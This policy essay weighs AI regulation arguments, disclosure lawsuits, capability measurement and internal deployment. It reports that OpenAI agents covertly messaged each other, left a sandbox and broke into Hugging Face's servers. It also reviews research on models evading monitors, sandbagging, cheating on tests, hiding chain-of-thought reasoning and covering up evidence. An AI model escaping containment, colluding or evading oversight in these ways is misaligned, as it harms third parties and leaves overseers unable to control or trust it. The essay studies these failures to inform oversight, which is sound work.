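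The disagreement depends heavily on what the winner of the race would get. Amodei thinks that careful developers can make the risks very small, so it matters a great deal whether a careful or a careless developer wins. MIRI thinks that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. If so, winning would be as disastrous for the winner as for everyone else, and racing alone in the earlier example would be worth far less than 4 points. Each company or government would then prefer to slow down if it trusted the others to do the same, and the main problem would be giving them good reason to trust one another.

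## The case for few or no new duties

Opponents of new duties for AI developers make several arguments, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the rest. Some think AI resembles earlier technologies, and others think that talk of rogue machines disguises ordinary engineering failures. Some companies argue that forcing them to publish information violates their constitutional rights, and many object to the cost of following different rules in different states. Several of the people who make these arguments favour some transparency.

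### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades. A laboratory may invent a better method quickly, but companies must then build products with it, and people must change how they work. Electric dynamos brought little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

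Narayanan and Kapoor think both the benefits and the dangers of AI come mainly from its use, so regulators should concentrate on use. For example, the health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The failure became clear only when hospitals used the tool on real patients.

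They also argue that a model can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster when either asks for a persuasive email, so a rule imposed on the model will either obstruct the marketer or let the fraudster through. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against fraud whether or not it involves AI. They favor screening orders for dangerous materials to prevent biological attacks.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers don't have to wait for a slow organisation to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse is instead that defenders can gain as much from AI as attackers do. Automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, yet these tools became a core part of defence. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help schools,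 hospitals and power grids catch up, an approach they call resilience. They doubt that restricting models can gain more than a few months, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons.

They consider a government intervention more "extraordinary", and so harder to justify, if it acts before anyone has shown harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 arguably did all three. California's SB 53 also acts before harm is shown and burdens developers, but the legislature passed it, and it mostly requires companies to publish and report.

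Narayanan and Kapoor therefore offer little support to anyone who opposes disclosure. They call transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk, and they favor incident reporting and whistleblower protection. By 2026 they also counted auditing and legal protection for safety researchers among the measures both camps agree on. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, says their argument does not extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes.

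The argument depends on people keeping control of how AI develops and spreads. Derek Thompson, a journalist, doubts this in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), because AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't expect. *AI is not normal technology* makes the more basic objection that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still differ in kind from earlier ones. The attack on Hugging Face is also a problem for a theory that the danger lies in how AI is used, because it began in a developer's own tests, before any customer or sector regulator was involved.

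In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, which he doesn't expect soon. He predicts that AI will take over any research task that people can specify, while people handle the hard-to-describe work between tasks. But in September he wrote that a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, would be a better target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power.

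Narayanan must take newer evidence seriously. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that this finding and similar evidence from OpenAI led some people to expect recursive self-improvement as early as next summer. Faster research with people still involved is compatible with Narayanan's view. The deciding question is whether progress continues when a company removes people from the research, and outsiders can't learn that without information from inside the company. Someone who believes AI is a normal technology therefore has a good reason to want companies to disclose at least that.

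### Engineering failures and "rogue" machines

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, headlines described machines that had gone rogue. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls this an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. But he admits it is hard to describe how the agents cooperated without such language, and he criticises OpenAI because it apparently knew for months that its agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki and didn't disclose it.

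Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, goes further in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, arguing that "very basic engineering practices" would have prevented the attack. She says OpenAI benefits from suggesting that its models have intentions, because it escapes responsibility and its products look extremely powerful. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues more broadly that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. Legislators who believe them may give the largest companies too much say over the rules.

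If companies are simply failing at engineering, existing law may already be able to hold them responsible. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, argues that the agents were following people's instructions to reach a goal by any means. He reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Deciding which person is harder. For an agent that escapes a test, the candidates might include the engineer who started it, the manager who approved the test and the company.

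Advertising is a plausible motive, but it is weak evidence against the story, because a company can profit from a frightening story that is true. OpenAI later interrupted training and cancelled a release, both expensive steps if the aim was publicity. METR also found that the attack was larger than one of its investigators had expected.

Khlaaf's engineering argument is stronger, but it assumes that a containment failure explains the whole incident. A weak sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them used the opening. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which contradicts Masnick's reading. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who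 used it for failures that are almost inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. If that description is right, better engineering would make such incidents rarer but wouldn't eliminate them.

Researchers could help decide between these accounts by giving the same models ordinary tasks in a well-built sandbox, forbidding them to leave it, and planting a few weaknesses. If the models almost never used the weaknesses, July's attack would look mainly like the result of bad containment and badly chosen goals. If they often did, the models' own tendencies would be a problem too. OpenAI's September 20 escape doesn't settle the question, because a person's mistake and a model's behaviour both contributed to it.

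Khlaaf's account also gives little support to the case for fewer duties. If a leading developer neglected basic precautions and another company was harmed as a result, that is a fairly conventional reason to inspect developers.

### xAI's lawsuit over training data

California's legislature passed AB 2013 unanimously in 2024, but a court can still strike it down. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The required information is quite modest. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), an illustrator who wonders whether the chatbot Grok learned from her drawings might find a dataset's source and collection dates. The law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

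Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok and has since become SpaceXAI, sued the state's attorney general on December 29, 2025. AI Law Wiki's *xAI v. Bonta* lists three constitutional claims:

- Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not take private property without compensation. xAI argues that facts about its datasets are trade secrets, which lose their value once competitors can read them.
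- The First Amendment protects a speaker's choice to stay silent as well as to speak. xAI argues that the law forces it to speak.
- Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a law must be clear enough to follow. xAI calls this one too vague.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law for xAI while the case continues. The trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI hadn't described its secrets specifically enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, so a company with a more specific complaint might do better.

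The speech claim depends on how strictly a court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wanted, the state must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny requires a law to advance a substantial interest directly without burdening more speech than necessary. The most lenient test lets a state require disclosure of factual, uncontroversial information about a product if the requirement reasonably serves a legitimate purpose and isn't unduly burdensome.

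Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny because he considered the summaries commercial speech. The court reasoned that they help people decide whether to use xAI's model or a competitor's (passage reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Lawfare, a law and national security site, points out that courts have traditionally reviewed disclosure laws less strictly than under intermediate scrutiny. Bernal also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

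xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to reverse the decision, and the court had not ruled by November 28. California maintains that informing the public is "an important governmental interest", as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. The institute that published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also supports the state. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, one of its legal fellows says that the companies shouldn't also decide what the public gets to know.

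Safety disclosures are less vulnerable than training-data summaries to xAI's takings claim, but probably more vulnerable to its free-speech claim. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets, so a developer would struggle to argue that the law takes them. But Bernal treated AB 2013's disclosures as commercial speech because they help customers choose, and that reason fits only part of SB 53. It fits the reports published with new models, but a framework that covers the risks of internal use may concern models that no customer can buy.

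A risk assessment also requires judgement, whereas a company can list its datasets without endorsing any theory. A company that regards AI catastrophe as science fiction could object that California makes it discuss catastrophe as a real possibility. The state could reply that SB 53 lets each company describe its own methods and reach its own conclusions.

A recent climate case gives some support to each side. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the Ninth Circuit ruled in November that California can make companies report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but it temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If judges drew a similar line for AI, requirements to disclose a model's release date and intended uses would probably survive, but a requirement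 to summarize its catastrophic risks might not.

The companies' case therefore depends on showing that safety disclosures resemble forced opinions more than lists of ingredients. The Ninth Circuit's choice of test will largely determine whether they can. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad ruling could nullify present and future transparency laws. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thinks such laws are still viable but that their wording matters more than many policymakers realise. Legislators might respond by asking companies for more facts and fewer judgements, although the public often needs the judgements most.

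### Costs and conflicting state rules

State legislators introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024, by Narayanan and Kapoor's count, and passed dozens. Each new law can require lawyers, records and staff at companies of any size. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue spends 0.4% of it on compliance, while a company with $10 million spends 20%.

This objection applies better to some laws than to others. AB 2013 has no exemption for small developers, but SB 53 spares smaller companies its heavier duties, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model is not a small business. State laws can also differ without conflicting. For example, a developer that meets New York's deadline for reporting incidents will also meet California's ordinary deadline.

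The federal government has nevertheless tried repeatedly to override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on judges, Congress, or states giving in to pressure.

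Congress has since considered several draft AI bills. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although Trahan is a Democrat. One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan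 updated the FRONTIER Act in November.

| | Effect on state laws | Duties on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Court challenges and pressure through federal funding | None directly |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three-year bar on laws about developing models | Disclosure of catastrophic risks; audits twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties on catastrophic risks | Frameworks and incident reports; outside verifiers for the largest |
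| Senate draft, September 2026 | Federal law overrides state AI laws | Duty of care; government could block unsafe models |
| Updated FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Federal floor, normally a minimum that states may exceed | Adds recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk |

All the congressional proposals combine new federal duties with limits on state law or minimum standards for it. The argument for uniform rules only supports having one set of rules, which could easily be stricter than California's. Only the executive order targets state laws without directly imposing duties to replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that we must choose between regulation and innovation, and note that a federal law recognising electronic signatures helped online commerce grow.

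People who favour preemption must show that the burden of differing state laws outweighs what can be learned from them. So far the states have copied one another closely, with a few additions. That could change, because California's new proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and a developer couldn't meet those requirements by lightly editing a document it had written for New York.

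Developers' financial accounts could settle much of this dispute by showing how much compliance costs rise when the New York and Illinois laws join California's in January. If costs barely rise, the burden of differing state rules is small, but if they nearly double or triple, the case for a single federal law becomes much stronger.

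## Whether capabilities can be measured well enough to report

All five positions assume that someone can tell what a model can do. California makes companies summarise their test results, and Amodei would let a government agency stop a training run based on such results. Even Narayanan's prediction that people will keep doing the hard-to-describe parts of research depends on measuring how well AI does those parts. Capability tests are now good enough to show the direction and rough speed of progress. They are much worse at showing how capable a particular model is, and worse still at showing how much AI speeds up AI research.

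### How a test works and what it can miss

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a typical evaluation. The evaluators connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and passes it the result of each action. They use a small set of practice tasks to choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The model then attempts each task in a larger set six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and the human reviewers rescore them where necessary. The runs should take about a day, but breakdowns and faulty tasks extend the work to at least one or two weeks.

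A score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a capable model may still fail for lack of good tools or computing power. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found that a fixed computing budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first, and that newer models gain more from a bigger budget. An evaluator who keeps the budget constant so that scores stay comparable may underestimate each new model by more than the last.

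Tests also run out of hard questions. Once a model solves nearly every task, a much stronger one can score only slightly higher. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released the next month, solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in that range at least some of the time.

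Outside evaluators often have little time to try a better set-up if the first one works badly. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to it for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. METR (2026) judged how far Claude Mythos 5.2 had advanced mainly from one task, a constrained version of a contest in training a small language model quickly, and from what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

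Scores can also overstate what an AI system can do. In a March 2026 research note, METR studied AI-written software changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. The people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of them. A score shows at least how well a system can do the tasks in the test, but the system may do worse at the job those tasks are supposed to represent.

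### The time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring AI ability in a unit anyone can understand, the time a task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. To set each task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and averages the times of those who succeed. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so the horizon is not the time a model spends working.

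To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's results. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub> *t*

where α reflects the model's ability and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when *p* is one half, so the 50% horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup> minutes. Suppose that β is 0.69, which means that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. A model with a 16-hour horizon then has even odds on a 16-hour task, odds of 2 to 1 on an 8-hour task and 4 to 1 on a 4-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is only four hours.

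A model's results can vary a lot among tasks of similar length, which an average doesn't show. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

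The figure for any single model is much less certain. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its tasks at the time gave unreliable results above 16 hours. At the current pace, the horizon would take nearly ten months to grow from 8.5 to 55 hours.

Outside analysts have found the trend more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human task times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to over four months of progress. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's strongest people attempted the hardest tasks,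 a possible bias that remains untested.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, don't dispute the exponential growth either. They point out that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 older tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead. They also found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

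Results from the old and new tasks don't agree well. In February, Cotra estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Nine months of growth at the current pace would bring the best public model to about 68 hours, but estimates from the new tasks reach at most 27. The February estimate may have been too high, since its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or the new tasks may be harder for AI than older ones of the same length. If a law restricted models with horizons above 40 hours, whether it applied to a model could depend on which tasks the evaluator chose.

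The measure may also lose its meaning for very long tasks. Several people can share the work of a month-long software project, though they can't usefully share an hour of debugging. Cotra suggests that AI agents might also split up a long project, and could then complete one much longer than their measured horizon if they can do each part. She doubts this would fully work, because planning how to divide the project is a long task too.

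### How quickly a report goes out of date

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*m*/3.6</sup> in *m* months. The table applies this to a 27-hour horizon.

| Time since the report | Growth | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 272 hours |

A year after an annual report comes out, the best models can do tasks ten times as long as those it describes. After six months, its figure is already less than a third of the current one. Publication delays make this worse. METR's September 23 observations of Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9, and at this pace the horizon would have grown by about 35% in between.

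Quarterly filings like those ARI proposes would be more current, but they would need more precise measurements. The top of the interval for Mythos Preview is more than six times the bottom, while horizons grow only 1.8-fold in a quarter. With errors that large, a company could honestly report a shorter horizon in a quarter when its models had improved. It would have to test more models on more long tasks before readers could learn much from the change between filings.

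### Clean tasks and real work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers a computer can check. They also require little background knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer rather than by an experienced employee, who may draw on years of knowledge about a project.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do in real jobs. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their models handle work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, time horizons derived from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

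This is a serious challenge to forecasts based on the benchmarks, but a weaker one to METR's measurements. The longer horizons come from converting scores on another index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, into hours, and are not METR's own results. Employees may also give models harder work as the models improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. Still, other evidence supports the challenge. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's index.

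METR has started to test work that needs judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These models are clearly improving, but this scale is too coarse to calculate a doubling time.

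The horizon is therefore a better guide to some dangers than to others. An official worried about automated hacking should take the 27-hour figure seriously, because it is easy to check whether an attack worked. The figure is much less informative about whether AI could choose and run a research programme by itself.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how its staff used the models. METR concluded in a May review that the report did not adequately support this argument.

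METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. People also judge their own speed badly. In a METR trial in 2025, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic flaw was the argument's focus on full automation, although AI could greatly accelerate research before it replaced the researchers.

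METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research by itself and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. It recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

Output is easier to count than opinion, but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, who also worked on the time-horizon paper, argued in July that individual researchers had probably become more than twice as productive, as METR summarises. His simplest model treats research output *Y* as a combination of code *C* and all other work *N*:

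*Y* = *C*<sup>*a*</sup> *N*<sup>1−*a*</sup>

Here *a* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If that share was one half, and they now produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, their overall output has grown by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. AI may write more lines to do the same job, and researchers may ask for code they would not have bothered to write themselves. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of what remains is almost worthless, the eightfold increase shrinks to a factor of about 2.7, and the gain in research output to a factor of about 1.6. Nobody outside Anthropic has the data to choose between these assumptions.

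Even an agreed figure for how much AI speeds up a company's researchers would not show how fast its models improve, because progress also depends on computing power. By one rough formula, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up overall progress by about 1.8 times, and doubling the pace of progress would require making them 3.5 times as productive. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling its pace of progress. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, but it relied on internal evidence, most of which it could not publish. A law that required companies to report their "AI speed-up" would have to specify which quantity to report.

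OpenAI's figures have similar problems. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August. But computing power had also grown, OpenAI left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success rates, and there was no controlled comparison, as the newsletter The Rundown AI pointed out.

Press reports disagree about what OpenAI measured. OpenAI found that agents needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Fortune took those hours as the time the agents worked, whereas Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* took them as the time a person would need. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so a task that takes an agent that long would be much harder than one that takes a person that long.

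Randomised trials avoid many of these problems but have become harder to run. Developers now have agents working on several tasks at once (METR, 2026), so it is difficult to tell how long any one task took. The computing shares in ARI's quarterly filings would be easier to obtain, but they measure how much research AI does, not how much faster research goes.

### Whether written reasoning is evidence

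Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An examiner can read these steps for signs that a model is cheating or deliberately doing badly. In the 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called reading these steps a promising but fragile way to oversee AI. On hard problems a model may need to write its steps down to keep track of them, which makes some of its plans visible. Korbak and colleagues warned that further training could make the text less informative, especially if developers rewarded models for reasoning that looked good. They wanted developers to measure how much the reasoning reveals and publish the results in system cards.

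According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. METR also had to rely partly on OpenAI, whose answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence that the results weren't misleading.

Experiments that year gave mixed results on whether models can hide what they are doing. In August METR found that Claude, GPT and Gemini models all struggled to evade monitors. In October METR reported that harder hidden tasks were easier to detect, but that small models could learn to evade larger monitors.

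In April 2026 METR tested whether models can control how they write their reasoning. A model that can't follow instructions about its reasoning will probably have difficulty disguising that reasoning. METR gave four models a small amount of training in following such instructions, then tested them on different kinds of tasks. Their average success rate rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The rate is still low, which is reassuring, but a little training tripled the models' success at a skill that would make their reasoning less trustworthy.

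Incriminating reasoning is much stronger evidence than innocent-looking reasoning. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs, and its reasoning reveals the cheating in 80% of those runs and never raises a false alarm. If the reasoning in a particular run looks innocent, the chance that the model cheated falls to about 2%. If the reasoning reveals the cheating in only 20% of those runs, the chance falls only to about 8%. A company that publishes innocent-looking reasoning without reporting how often reasoning reveals cheating therefore gives readers little reason for confidence.

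The record must also be complete. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended that companies protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as they protect other critical security systems (METR's *Updates*).

### What would settle the question

Two independent teams could test the same models on fresh tasks, each with its own scaffold and several computing budgets. If the horizons they measured usually agreed to within a factor of 1.5, the figures would be precise enough for quarterly reports and perhaps for legal thresholds. If the horizons often differed by a factor of three, which is nearly six months of progress, companies could usefully report trends, but lawmakers shouldn't attach penalties to a particular number. METR could release the data ErnestScribbler has requested on who attempted which tasks, so others could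 check the doubling time for bias.

To measure how much AI speeds up research, a company could assign its newest model to some research teams at random and an older one to the rest, then have people who don't know which team used which model judge the results. METR published a small pilot of this kind on November 30. Each participant had eight working hours to speed up the same training script, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Giving everyone the same task prevents people with better models from choosing different work, but one script can't show whether AI helps researchers decide what to study. A longer trial inside a company could test that.

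Examiners could test whether written reasoning can be trusted by getting models to misbehave in known ways and counting how often the reasoning reveals it. They would have to repeat the test with each new model, because training can change the result. If the detection rate stayed high, reasoning that showed no misbehavior would be some evidence that there was none. If the rate fell, examiners would have to judge models by their actions, using records that the models can't alter.

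## Whether outsiders learn what happens inside the companies

A company can measure its models well and still keep the results to itself. In the best-documented cases of 2026, the public learned what had happened weeks or months later, and in two cases only after someone outside the company found the evidence.

### Models in use before their announcement

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company's staff had already had access to the model for at least six weeks, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

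Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the model for misaligned behaviour before wide internal use. The public could not ask whether 24 hours was enough until long after the test.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives several reasons to worry about models that only employees use. Companies often remove safeguards for their own researchers. They may also let a model change code, start training runs or operate other AI systems, which a customer's chatbot can't do. Internal models help to build later ones, so a company's private decisions affect what everyone else eventually gets. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, or one that an attacker has taken over, could plant flaws in software or corrupt its successors' training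 data. Early in 2026, METR assessed whether agents inside four companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge or permission.

Outsiders also learn about released models from customer complaints, researchers' tests and journalists' reports of failures. They get no such evidence about an internal model unless it affects someone outside the company, as OpenAI's agents did twice in 2026.

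### What the rules miss

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal as they stood in January 2026. They found that a company could use a powerful model internally for a long time without officials learning much about it.

The rules may not cover some internal use at all. The federal bill defines deployment as giving people outside the company access to a model, so its ban on deploying a model without complying would not apply to a model used only internally. The California and New York laws do cover internal use, and call for a company to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines that word. In Europe, the rules probably cover a model that a company builds into a system for its own use, although this reading is untested.

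The rules also suit products released in distinct versions, whereas a company can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and adjusts daily throughout February. By March the system may be much more capable, even though no single adjustment met the company's own definition of a material change. The state has to wait for the quarterly summary, and Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use would fit inside one quarter.

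Officials may not know what to ask about. The federal bill would let them demand a model's code, training data and weights, but only if they already knew which developer to approach. New York's register will list developers but not their internal models. California receives summaries without the underlying test results and has no independent way to check the summaries. When a company keeps a model to itself, Europe's AI Office mainly gets the company's general safety framework instead of a detailed report on the model.

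### What a company could disclose

Charnock and colleagues describe what a useful account of internal use would contain. Their proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also use it. The table gives one item from each of their four categories.

| Category | Example of a disclosure | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
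| Capabilities | Share of the computing power for running models internally that goes to internally deployed models | Helps outsiders judge how fast AI is taking over AI research | Rivals may speed up their own work in response |
| Usage | Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Indicates how large an accident could become | May attract criticism if the share is low |
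| Safety mitigations | How the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards | Gives outsiders a reason to trust the safeguards, or to question them | May reveal weaknesses to attackers |
| Governance | Which internal uses the company prohibits | Shows whether the company has considered the main dangers | Rivals with equally weak rules may use them as an excuse |

To limit the risks, companies would publish summaries and give the details to regulators or evaluators in confidence. They would report after every significant change and at least every 90 days. Maheshwari and colleagues similarly want a new risk report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use. If Anthropic had followed that advice, it would have explained at the start of the six weeks why Mythos Preview was safe. The guide also offers a single format that would meet the requirements of California,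 New York and Europe.

Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports without access to the models. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false statement stays on the record. But an honest report can still be incomplete if its writers don't know what their colleagues have seen, which was part of the problem at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

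The dates below come from OpenAI's own account, except for the alert of June 27, which CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a first message for other agents | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One internal team |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, but the run continues | Unclear |
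| July 4–5 | An internal software service fails, and OpenAI opens a security incident | Security staff, who see only part of the problem |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers | Nobody at OpenAI, it seems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by unknown AI agents | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects it to Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
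| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public, now with most of the history |

The observation in late May was the best chance to prevent the attack. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know that agents had built themselves a message board. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing. By July 8 the agents had a new board, and by July 11 they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

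OpenAI discovered its part in the attack almost by accident. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company contacted Hugging Face on July 16 to ask whether the attack had affected it too. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. By then Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

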